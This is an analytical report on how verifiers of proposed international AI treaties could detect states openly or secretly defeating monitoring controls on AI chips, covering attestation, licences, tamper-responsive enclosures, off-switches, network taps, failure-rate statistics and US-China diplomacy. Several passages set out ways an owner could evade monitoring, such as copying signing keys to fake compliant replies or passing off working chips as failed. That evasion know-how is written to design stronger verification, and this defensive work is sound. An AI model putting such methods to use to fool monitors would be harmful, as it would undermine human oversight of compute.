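# Open Defeat of AI Chip Controls as an Early Warning of Treaty Breakout

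## Background: AI agreements, monitored chips and breakout

Several proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence would limit the size of the AI systems anyone may train, and would verify compliance by monitoring the specialised chips that training needs. A state that joins such an agreement and later wants to train a forbidden system has to free some of those chips from the controls, unless it has others hidden. It can do this openly, by cutting inspectors off from the chips, or secretly, while still sending the usual signs of compliance. An open break is itself a signal, and it may reach the other parties before the state has trained anything. No such agreement exists yet, so claims about this signal rely on drafts, models and the record of nuclear arms control.

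### Why the proposals watch chips

Developers measure how much computing a training run uses in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is a single arithmetical step, such as multiplying two numbers. Frontier runs need so many that only thousands of specialised chips, working together for weeks or months, can perform them.

That dependence gives a treaty something physical to control. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists, sets out the case. The computing power used for frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, and it sits in large data centres that are easier to observe than data or algorithms. Outsiders can count chips and withhold them, whereas algorithms can be copied freely. The chip supply also depends on a few companies. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most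 advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia designs most of the chips.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls computing power a convenient point of control but lists several developments that could weaken that control over time. Better algorithms may reduce the number of chips a dangerous system needs, developers may spread training over many small sites, and countries may learn to make advanced chips at home.

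### The draft agreement

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until they can do so safely, which the drafters think may take decades. People could keep using today's AI in the meantime.

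People can want monitored chips without sharing MIRI's view of the danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes scenarios in which governments restrict the size of new training runs to ease a race between them, and points out that even a mild slowdown would need verification.

The MIRI draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must obtain approval and accept monitoring, while smaller runs are unrestricted. The draft also forbids any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. (An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.) MIRI's later, shorter *Summary* keeps all these figures and adds a ban on post-training (refining a model after its basic training) above 10^23 FLOP. A technical body set up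 by the treaty would update the figures, and in an emergency its director could change the key ones for up to thirty days without the governing council's approval.

By current standards, 10^24 FLOP is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. By one estimate that MIRI cites, some thirty models had passed 10^25 by 2025. A state that broke the agreement would therefore have existing models to build on and people who had already trained models above 10^24 FLOP.

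An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. At 40 per cent of that speed, sixteen H100s would need roughly eighteen days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24. Ten thousand would reach 10^24 in about three days, less than the five days the draft gives a party to answer an inquiry. The small clusters that the draft leaves alone are therefore of little use for a forbidden run, but a large data centre could exceed the 10^24 limit within days. Doing so would be a violation, but it would be very unlikely to give a state superintelligence.

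The thresholds become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, which is below the threshold for reporting. This is why the draft restricts algorithm research as well as training.

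The verifier is the other state or international body that checks whether a party keeps the agreement, and covered chips are those the party must declare and submit to monitoring. In the MIRI draft, human inspectors with continuing physical access to the sites do the checking at first. Later, chips might do part of it themselves through attestation, a cryptographically signed report from a chip about its identity, state or use, or through a licence, a signed and expiring permission that the chip needs in order to keep working. Scher and colleagues consider remote attestation immature and think that owners could probably get round it if the verifier did not know where the chips were. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus that such hardware could be used for verification between states. Experts' estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

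### Breakout and the time it leaves

Breakout is a party's attempt to gain a prohibited AI capability before others can stop it. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it means a rapid move from permitted nuclear work to a bomb. Barnett and Scher use "breakout time" to mean how long an actor would need to carry out particular prohibited AI activities. They leave open how long a state building secret data centres would need, and how controls in the chips would change that.

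The following timeline illustrates the intervals with invented numbers. On day 0, a state disables the controls on a large data centre. On day 14, the verifier concludes that a violation is under way. The other parties then need 90 days to stop the project or offset it. If left alone, the state would have its prohibited system on day 200.

| Interval | Starts with | Ends with | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
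| Breakout time | the first prohibited step | the prohibited capability | 200 days |
| Detection time | the first prohibited step | the verifier's conclusion that a violation is under way | 14 days |
| Warning time | the verifier's conclusion | the prohibited capability | 186 days |
| Response time | the verifier's conclusion | the point at which others have stopped or offset the breakout | 90 days |

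Warning time is breakout time minus detection time, or zero if detection comes after the capability has been acquired. The warning is long enough if the other parties can complete their response within it. In the example, they finish with 96 days to spare. If the verifier had reached its conclusion on day 150, they would have had 50 days for a response that takes 90.

The clock starts with the first prohibited step, which may be the tampering itself, well before any training. Detection time ends only when the verifier reaches a conclusion. A missing report on day 1 is evidence, but detection time keeps running until the verifier decides what the missing report means.

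*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies much the same test to a pause between two countries, one ahead of the other in AI. If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader stays paused until it has detected the cheating and put its response into effect. The agreement is safe for the leader only if it completes both steps, or the pause ends, before the follower catches up. The time the follower needs to catch up shrinks because the world's stock of computing power grows even while both sides comply. In the paper's calibrated model, it falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 months after a year and 5.74 months after two. On those figures, detection and response that took nine months in total would be fast enough when the treaty was signed but too slow a year later. A treaty that also held back chip production would slow the decline. The MIRI draft goes partway by restricting research into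 more efficient chips, but it allows factories to keep producing under monitoring.

Scher and colleagues know that breakout time is a weak point of their plan. Because the plan leaves chips in existence, a country that decided to flout the agreement might build superintelligence quickly. If the coalition instead dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, they think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. They accept the shorter breakout time so that present AI can stay in use, and they rely on strong verification and the political will to enforce the treaty. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the fastest build of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and the fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale one is twelve months. A state that turns covered chips in its working data centres to forbidden work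 skips this stage, so the verifier cannot count on months of visible construction as a warning.

### Open and hidden defeat

An open, or overt, defeat disables a chip's controls in a way that the verifier notices immediately or at the next check. For example, a government might send the inspectors home and order a data centre to disconnect its covered chips from the verifier's network, so that the next scheduled reports don't arrive. A hidden, or covert, defeat disables the controls while the verifier keeps receiving signs of compliance. For example, the data centre might keep reporting that its chips are answering users' questions with an approved model when a large share of them are training a prohibited one.

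These terms are narrower than the MIRI draft's covert and overt violations. A secret laboratory of undeclared chips is a covert violation, but it does not defeat any chip's controls, because its chips never had controls that reported to the verifier. Scher and colleagues concede that their methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones. They counter those by denying chips to outsiders and by enforcement, which ranges from diplomacy and sanctions to force in extreme cases.

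The draft requires a state to give twelve months' notice before withdrawing lawfully. That is three times the four-month benchmark used in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, which is at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 international agreements. During the notice period, the coalition may act to ensure that the departing state does not keep the means to pursue superintelligence. A state that wanted the forbidden capability would have little reason to withdraw this way, because it would lose its chips before it left. Openly defeating the chip controls would give it the same freedom without the wait, but would also reveal that it was violating the agreement.

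The first question is whether openly breaking the controls exposes a state early enough for others to act. The second is whether a state would break them openly at all, since one that can deceive the verifier has an obvious reason to do so. A warning that depends on open violations is of little use if every serious violator cheats in secret. The two questions are connected because better defences against hidden defeat leave a determined state with fewer ways to break out secretly.

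### Where diplomacy stands

As of early December 2026, the United States and China were holding talks on advanced AI but had announced nothing that would limit training or place chips under monitoring. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI in September as part of trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and open a channel for AI-related incidents, according to the Chinese account in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system for notifying the other government of an accident, such as an autonomous AI agent breaking into foreign websites. They did not expect comprehensive governance of AI.

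Xi and Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI but included no major breakthrough. The two leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

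The United States and China are in dispute over chips. A US rule that took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting extends export controls to certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, cites a person familiar with the Chinese developer Moonshot, who said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all such access. That supports the premise that chips constrain large training runs. But a state can restrict another's chip supply unilaterally, whereas treaty monitoring would require each state to open its data centres to the other.

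The quarrel may also make a later agreement harder to verify. Bessent said that Chinese buyers were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they may buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own chip industry. He thought that industry was probably many years behind. Analysts in Lin's report expect Huawei's chips to fill part of the gap by 2027. Today a verifier could count most of the world's advanced AI chips as they left TSMC. If China makes more of its own, the count will depend more on access to factories in China, which would itself be under inspection.

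## How a chip reveals that its controls have been broken

A verifier cannot directly see what a chip is computing. It learns of an open defeat when a scheduled message is missing or wrong, or when an inspector finds a physical trace. Researchers have proposed three signals that a chip could produce: attestation, licence renewal and tamper response. They differ in what a state has to break and in whether its chips still work afterwards.

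### Attestation

Attestation relies on a pair of matching keys. The chip holds a private key and uses it to sign messages. The verifier holds the corresponding public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. Nvidia's H100 already carries keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip, according to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which reviews twenty mechanisms for monitoring and controlling AI hardware. A check would run as follows:

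1. The verifier sends the chip a nonce, a random number that it has never used before, and sets a deadline for the reply.
2. The chip measures its own firmware (the low-level software that operates it) and its settings. It may add a record of how much it has computed.
3. The chip signs these measurements together with the nonce and sends them back.
4. The verifier checks the signature, the nonce and the time of arrival, and compares the measurements with those of an approved chip.

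The nonce prevents an owner from reusing old replies. Without it, an owner could save the chip's replies from a week of compliant work and send them again every week afterwards, while the chip did something else. Each new nonce is a number the owner cannot predict, so a saved reply would contain the wrong one.

The deadline can also limit how far away the chip could be. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge came from at most 1,500 kilometres away. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a verifier could estimate a chip's position by combining response times measured from several servers at known locations. A slow reply leaves the position uncertain, because ordinary network congestion also causes delay, but the verifier could assume the worst. Location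 matters for a treaty because an owner might get round remote attestation if nobody knew where the chips were, as MIRI's drafters feared.

Open interference can make a chip fail the verifier's check in several ways. If the owner disconnects the chip, the deadline passes without a reply. If the owner changes the firmware but leaves the key alone, the chip signs measurements that no longer match the approved ones. If the interference destroys the key, the chip may still reply, but the signature will be invalid. In each case the verifier knows that the check has failed, but it may not know why, since a power cut also prevents a reply.

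A state that had extracted a chip's private key could hide all of these signs. It could use another machine to answer every new challenge with the right nonce, a valid signature and a description of a compliant chip. The nonce shows only that someone with the key wrote the reply after the challenge went out. Without the key, the state would have to leave the challenges unanswered, and the defeat would be visible. O'Gara and colleagues therefore treat keys that owners cannot read as a requirement for location checks to work.

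If each chip has its own key, a state needs the key for every chip whose replies it wants to fake. A state that controlled the factory might avoid attacking each chip by keeping copies of the keys. Ansari considers supply-chain tampering the more serious threat from states, because a single hidden flaw can spread through a whole production run, while physical attacks are hard to repeat on thousands of chips. Inspectors would therefore want to see how factories create and store the keys.

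Even an honest reply may show only that a genuine chip is running approved firmware, not what the chip is working on. Ansari judges that attestation of whole training runs still needs research, partly because the secure mode on Nvidia's chips did not yet extend across many chips at once. That limit has since eased, and Intel now lists multi-chip attestation for the H100 and the newer B200 in its own verification service. But a frontier run may use a hundred thousand chips, and proving what a group of chips trained is harder than checking their identity.

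### Licence renewal

O'Gara and colleagues divide licensing into a licence that expires, a meter that tracks use, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when it has no valid licence.

In a typical exchange, the chip generates a nonce and the owner passes it to the verifier. If the verifier approves further use, it signs a licence for that nonce and sends it back. The chip checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and extends its allowance. This reverses the roles in attestation, since the chip issues the challenge and the verifier signs the reply. Because the nonce is new each time, the owner cannot use the same licence twice. Alternatively, the verifier can number the licences in order, and the chip rejects any number it has already passed. Each licence also contains a device number, so the owner cannot use the licence on other chips.

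A licence can expire after a set time or a set amount of computation. To measure computation, the meter might count arithmetic operations, energy used, data moved to memory or clock cycles (the regular ticks that pace a chip's work). O'Gara and colleagues cite an argument for using clock cycles, because they are fairly easy to track and indicate well how much training a chip has done.

How a licence expires determines when the verifier should expect a renewal request. If licences last a week, every working chip must request a renewal weekly, so a missing request is easy to notice. If a licence covers a fixed number of operations, a busy chip needs a new one soon, while an idle chip may not need one for months. The verifier then has to know roughly how heavily the chips are being used before it can call a request overdue.

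When a state cuts contact, the requests stop. Its chips keep running until they use up their remaining allowance, then stop unless the state has disabled the meter, the throttle or the licence check.

### Tamper response

Attestation and licensing depend on circuits inside a building that the suspected party controls. Tamper protection makes those circuits harder to reach or ensures that reaching them has consequences. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish between tamper-evident and tamper-respondent measures. A tamper-evident seal lets an inspector tell quickly and cheaply that someone has opened a case, though it does not prevent them from opening it. A tamper-respondent device reacts to tampering, for example by deleting its keys.

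A tamper-respondent enclosure might contain a fine electrical mesh, or sensors that track its resistance and other properties. When a reading falls outside the normal range, a circuit erases the signing key and may also disable the chip. The chip then fails attestation at the verifier's next check. The enclosure does not need to send an alarm during the break-in, and the owner could block one anyway. Erasing the key also prevents the owner from using it to fake compliance. If the sensors work, an attempt to defeat the controls secretly becomes visible to the verifier.

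The sensors need power, so they cannot detect tampering during shipping or outages unless the device carries a battery. O'Gara and colleagues describe an alternative that derives the key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure. Damage to the enclosure changes those variations, so the device can no longer reproduce the key, even if the damage occurred while the power was off.

Some commercial devices that store cryptographic keys already erase them when someone tampers with the case. AI chips are harder to enclose because they draw hundreds of watts, and the enclosure has to let the heat out without leaving an opening for tampering. Technicians also need to replace faulty parts. The sensors can't be too sensitive either, because even a low rate of false alerts would interrupt training on a cluster of thousands of chips.

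### Chips that keep running and chips that stop

A report-only chip keeps computing when its reports stop, so its owner could disconnect a data centre from the verifier's network and start a forbidden run the same day without damaging any hardware. If the chips are fail-closed, they stop when their licence lapses or they detect tampering, so the owner has to defeat the lock on enough chips for a large run before they are of much use.

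| Type of chip | What the owner has done | What the verifier receives | Can the chip do forbidden work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report-only | Disconnected the chip | Nothing | Yes, immediately |
| Report-only | Copied the signing key | Valid replies | Yes |
| Fail-closed | Disconnected the chip | Nothing | Only until its allowance runs out |
| Fail-closed | Defeated the lock and disconnected the chip | Nothing | Yes |
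| Fail-closed | Defeated the lock and copied the signing key | Valid replies | Yes |

The table applies to chips that do not check what kind of work they are doing. A more elaborate chip might block a prohibited training run even while its licence was valid.

Some designs fall between the two types. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance. Ten thousand such chips would do the work of a hundred at normal performance, which is enough for maintenance and testing but of little use for a large run.

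Fail-closed chips give a stronger guarantee, but states may refuse them because whoever issues the licences can shut down another country's data centres. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because the few states that produce advanced chips, above all the United States, would hold that power. Nvidia has also objected, arguing in August 2025 that its chips should have no kill switches or backdoors because hackers could exploit them, as Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. A treaty might therefore end up with report-only chips even if engineers could build something stricter.

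### The embedded off-switch

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a fail-closed design that Ansari regards as the most detailed so far. It would place thousands of small "security blocks" throughout each chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data between parts of the chip, and performs it only while its allowance is above zero. The allowance is zero when the chip powers on. A valid licence raises it by a set amount, and each operation lowers it by one.

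A fault in any one part of the chip would spoil the whole computation, so an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the ordinary circuits beside them. Petrie argues that having many blocks reverses the usual situation in computer security, where defenders have to succeed every time and an attacker only once.

Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. The nonces are 128 bits long, and Petrie assumes about 36 trillion past licences, so the chance that a new nonce matches an old one is about 10^-25. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each would use roughly that many licences in five years, at two licences per block per day. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would need 200 million licences a day, so the verifier would have to automate the exchange.

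Petrie designed the off-switch mainly against a secret non-state project with a budget of around a billion dollars. A treaty would face a more ambitious version of the threat, in which a state that has the chips openly tries to unlock them. Petrie also considers attacks on the system that issues the licences. An attacker could steal the licensing key and authorise unlimited use, or destroy every copy of it and disable the chips permanently. He suggests requiring several independent parties to sign each licence, using different keys for different batches of chips, and storing backups in several places. Licences would last for days, so that a broken network connection would not immediately stop legitimate work.

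The off-switch is better at preventing unauthorised use than at revealing that someone has broken it. In the main design the blocks hold no secrets, so an attacker has none to steal, but a renewal request also does not prove that a working block produced it. A state that had secretly unlocked its chips could keep requesting licences it no longer needed, and the verifier would see ordinary traffic. To reveal a hidden defeat, the chip would also need some form of attestation with a protected key, or inspectors would have to examine samples.

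Ansari doubts the size estimate. Circuits that resist sophisticated attacks need extra components, and experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that 40,000 transistors per block will barely be enough. Even blocks several times larger would take up only a few per cent of an H100, so the objection matters more for design effort than for chip area. The greater practical limit is that manufacturers would have to build the blocks into new chips, because they cannot add them to chips already in data centres.

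### The guarantee processor

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG, which puts each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor". This processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read the data and instructions that pass in either direction, and it signs statements about what the chip has done.

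Guarantee processors on many chips could combine their records into one claim, for example that a model took less than 10^24 FLOP to train. The verifier would learn that the run was within the limit without learning the exact total or anything about the model. This is much closer to what a treaty needs than a statement that the firmware is valid.

If someone tampers with the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secrets on both chips, including the signing key. It can optionally also blow many microscopic fuses, leaving the AI chip permanently unusable. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit apart from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A state could then accept the enclosures without fearing that a rival might destroy its chips from abroad.

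In its simplest form, the guarantee processor is report-only, so it verifies claims but enforces nothing. It can also enforce rules, such as a limit on training or a requirement for a current licence. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a fail-closed version might block the chip unless the owner installs a firmware update about every three months. A treaty that relied on this rule to stop a training run would need a much shorter interval, because a large data centre could pass the MIRI draft's limit within days.

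According to Ansari, one enclosure will be easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks, but the guarantee processor becomes a single point of failure. Nobody has published how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic had to pass through a second processor. Ansari still prefers this approach for international verification. It has a clear advantage over the off-switch for early warning, because a break-in destroys the key that the owner would need to pretend that the controls still work.

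Ansari also argues for a more modest standard than "tamper-proof". If a state attacks its own chips, the attack should leave evidence that others can find later, as in the nuclear safeguards run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). This standard suits an alarm, which only has to reveal the attack, whereas the lock on a fail-closed chip has to withstand it.

### Network taps, seals and cameras

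A verifier could also install its own equipment around chips it does not trust. O'Gara and colleagues consider retrofits especially valuable because factories are producing growing numbers of chips without built-in controls, and new designs take years to reach data centres.

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. Taps on the links between servers would let the verifier measure how much data the chips exchange, which tends to be high when many of them train one model together. The verifier could also keep a protected record of selected traffic and later ask the owner to explain it. The verifier could check the explanation by repeating a small part of the computation on machines that both sides trust. Ansari describes a similar proposal for checking training logs on a neutral cluster that the parties agree on.

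Seals on racks and unused network ports show whether someone has opened them since the last inspection. Cameras show who opened them, and may show this immediately if they transmit live. Power meters can help detect large training runs, which draw a lot of electricity for long periods. The BLOOM language model drew an average of about 150 kilowatts during training. But other scientific computing can look much the same on a meter, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake it for AI training.

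These measures work even if a state has extracted every key from its chips, because the record comes from the verifier's own equipment. But a tap covers only the cable it is attached to, so inspectors need to know the data centre's whole layout and seal it against changes. Traffic is also less informative when training methods need little communication. The machines that trained INTELLECT-1 across scattered sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Software that recognises training from power and network data has reached 95 per cent accuracy, but on ordinary workloads that nobody was trying to disguise.

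An open defeat of these devices is easy to notice. The tap stops transmitting, the camera goes dark, or an inspector finds a broken seal or is refused entry. But none of the devices can stop a chip, so a data centre that relies on them is in the same position as one with report-only chips.

### How ready the technology is

In April 2026, Ansari rated the simplest mechanisms as the most mature. Inspectors could visit data centres and operators could meter their power today. Software-based location checks, and remote attestation using existing chips' security features, still require engineering but no fundamental research. Ansari classes off-switches, guarantee processors and tamper-resistant meters as plausible but without working prototypes, and joint control of training runs by several governments as speculative.

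Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop built-in mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to carry them. Work begun at the end of 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible, but they are its proponents, and they concede that early versions may have to compromise on security.

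Existing chips can do part of the job, but specialists do not consider current secure hardware robust against a state that physically possesses it.

Location checks are the most developed. Dorsey (2026) points out in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated the delay-based method on H100s. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. That is little for a treaty, but a network designed to resist a hostile state would probably cost more.

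Nvidia also has a commercial product, location software introduced in 2025 that customers could choose to install. It identified the country where a chip was operating and had no kill switch, according to Wccftech. The current version, Fleet Intelligence, collects measurements from each chip, signs them with a certificate on the device and sends them to an Nvidia service that returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia runs these attestation checks daily or on demand. The program on the owner's server can read data but cannot change how the machine is set up, so the system only reports results. The checks work on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper chips, which include the H100.

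On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to Nvidia, the tool already monitored more than 100,000 chips. That is about the number in a single large training cluster. Nvidia will also continue to check in person that chips are where they should be. It has not disclosed what it will do if a customer fails to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

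Fleet Intelligence shows that a company can run routine attestation on a large scale with customers who want to keep buying chips, but not that attestation would survive an attack by a government. Because the reports go to an American company, China would be unlikely to accept the same arrangement in a treaty.

### Chip-security legislation

The US Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, aims to stop smugglers from diverting advanced AI chips to China. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements potentially infeasible. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote that month, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, as reported in Bloomberg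 Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

Nvidia's engineers seem to have been less doubtful than its trade association. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said the company's representatives told him in technical discussions that chip tracking was feasible. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

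Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites unnamed sources who said congressional leaders had agreed by early December to include the bill in the annual defence package. Congress had not yet passed the package, though it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department could choose signals that verify a chip's location or settle for periodic audits. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner could move chips before a scheduled visit. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

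The Act could pay for some of the technology that a treaty verifier would need, especially if the Commerce Department chose location signals over audits. But it deals only with where a chip is, and a verifier would also need to know what the chip is doing. The Act covers only chips that leave the United States, not those in American data centres or those that Chinese companies make at home. Verifiers of an agreement between the two countries would have to monitor both.

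## Telling defection from faults, outages and protest

A chip may miss a report because it has burned out, its site has lost power, or someone has attacked the server that issues licences. A government may also have cut the connection on purpose without planning to train a forbidden system. An open defeat gives useful warning only if the verifier can tell it apart from these cases.

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis of US plans to track exported chips by the think tank CSIS, warns against reading a missing signal as diversion or tampering, because large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once and many data centres sit behind firewalls or deliberately have no outside connection. The warning applies most strongly to buyers who never agreed to keep their chips in contact. A treaty could require every covered chip to respond even when idle, which would leave faults and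 outages as the main innocent explanations for a missing signal.

### How often chips fail

The best public figures on faults come from companies that train large models, where one faulty chip can interrupt thousands of others. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100s. That is about 17 interruptions per 100 chips per year.

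Newer data give both lower and higher rates. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) describe a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 chips that had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. If each server held eight chips, the rate was roughly 10 per cent per chip per year. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, they estimate a failure every 18 minutes, or 29 per cent per chip per year.

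These figures count interruptions to a training job, not chips that failed permanently. In the 32,000-chip job, fewer than a third of the interruptions came from the AI chip itself or its memory. The rest came from sources such as storage drives, network cables, software bugs and maintenance, and a chip can be used again once engineers fix the problem. The share of chips that go silent permanently must be lower than the interruption rate, but these data do not show how much lower.

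An outage can stop every chip at a site from responding at once. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studied Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 1,168 AI chips, over 855 days. Delta had eight system-wide outages: three from network faults, two from file-system errors, two for maintenance and one from power fluctuations during a tornado. None resulted from a chip error. On average, each server was available 99.5 per cent of the time. At that rate, if unavailable chips could not answer the verifier, about 500 chips in a fleet of 100,000 would be unresponsive at any given moment.

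The design of the controls can make defection harder to tell from an outage. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo on guarantee processors, considers a fail-safe that would destroy a chip automatically if its protective circuit lost power. This would stop an owner from cutting the power to tamper with the chip, but a long blackout could also destroy a whole building of chips in a state that had not defected.

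With fail-closed chips, an attack on the licence server could stop data centres in several countries. The verifier could treat the spread of the failure as evidence against defection by a single state, which would disable the controls only on its own chips. It would still need to check each country afterwards, because a state could use the confusion to unlock its chips while everyone's renewals were overdue.

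### Sudden losses and slow ones

Suppose, for illustration, that a state has 100,000 covered chips and 9 per cent of them fail permanently each year. About 25 chips then go silent on an average day. If the failures are independent, the daily count has a standard deviation of about five, so on most days the verifier will see between 15 and 35.

If a thousand chips went silent on the same day, there would almost certainly be a common cause, such as a broken network switch or a government order, and the verifier could start investigating which it was.

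A patient state might instead take five working chips a day and report them as broken. A day with 30 silent chips looks much like a day with 25, but over a year the state would collect about 1,800 working chips. If these were H100s and the state could run them freely, they would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 16 days, at the speed assumed earlier.

Random variation would not hide this for long. If the verifier knew that the normal failure rate was exactly 9 per cent, it would expect 222 silent chips in the first nine days and count 267, a surplus of three standard deviations. Over a year it would expect 9,000, give or take a hundred or so, and count more than 10,800.

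In practice the verifier would know the normal rate much less precisely. A compliant fleet with a failure rate of 10.8 per cent would produce the same count, and the interruption rates calculated above range from 10 to 29 per cent. A longer count reduces the random error but does not correct a wrong assumption about the normal rate.

Failure rates also change within a single company. At Meta, according to Salpekar and colleagues, faulty chip computation was once the leading cause of interruptions and is now the fourth. Faults in devices attached to the servers' internal connections were once negligible but now account for 18 per cent. Failures can also cluster. The engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers. A state that planned ahead could report working chips as broken from the first day of the agreement, so that the verifier's baseline failure rate already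 included the diversion.

### Asking for the broken chips

The verifier can largely avoid this problem by asking to see the failed chips. An agreement could give owners two weeks to restore contact with a silent chip or hand it over for inspection. In the example, about 25 chips would fail each day, few enough for inspectors to examine each one.

A state diverting five chips a day would have nothing to hand over in their place. From the fifteenth day, five more chips would become overdue every day, and the verifier could see this without knowing whether the normal failure rate was 9 or 11 per cent. If the state returned each chip just before its deadline, it would never have more than about 70 outside monitoring at once.

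A dead chip cannot produce a cryptographic signature, so inspectors would need another way to identify it, such as a physical mark recorded when the state first declared the chip. Otherwise the state could hand over scrap and keep the working chip. Owners might also refuse to give up hardware that could still hold secrets, but they could destroy it in front of the inspectors instead.

Honest owners should usually be able to explain a failure. Meta's engineers listed the cause as unknown for only 1 per cent of the interruptions in the 32,000-chip job. When they deliberately introduced about 1,500 failures as a test, their diagnostic tool identified the right server 97.8 per cent of the time. The logs belong to the owner, so they cannot replace inspection, but an owner who repeatedly could not explain failures would deserve closer attention.

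### What an alarm means

How seriously to take an alarm depends partly on how likely defection seemed beforehand. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

odds of defection after the alarm = odds before × (chance of the alarm if the state is defecting ÷ chance of the alarm if it is complying)

Suppose the alarm is a whole site staying silent for a week. In a given month, a state that is breaking out openly has a 90 per cent chance of setting it off, while a complying state has a 1 per cent chance. If the verifier previously thought there was a 1 per cent chance of defection, the odds were 1 to 99. The alarm multiplies those odds by 90, giving 90 to 99, or a probability of about 48 per cent.

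Now suppose the state also turns inspectors away, and that a defecting state is 20 times as likely to do this as a complying state whose site has gone silent. The last column of the table includes this evidence. All the inputs are invented.

| Chance of defection beforehand | After a week of silence | After the state also refuses inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% | 64% |
| 1% | 48% | 95% |
| 10% | 91% | 99.5% |

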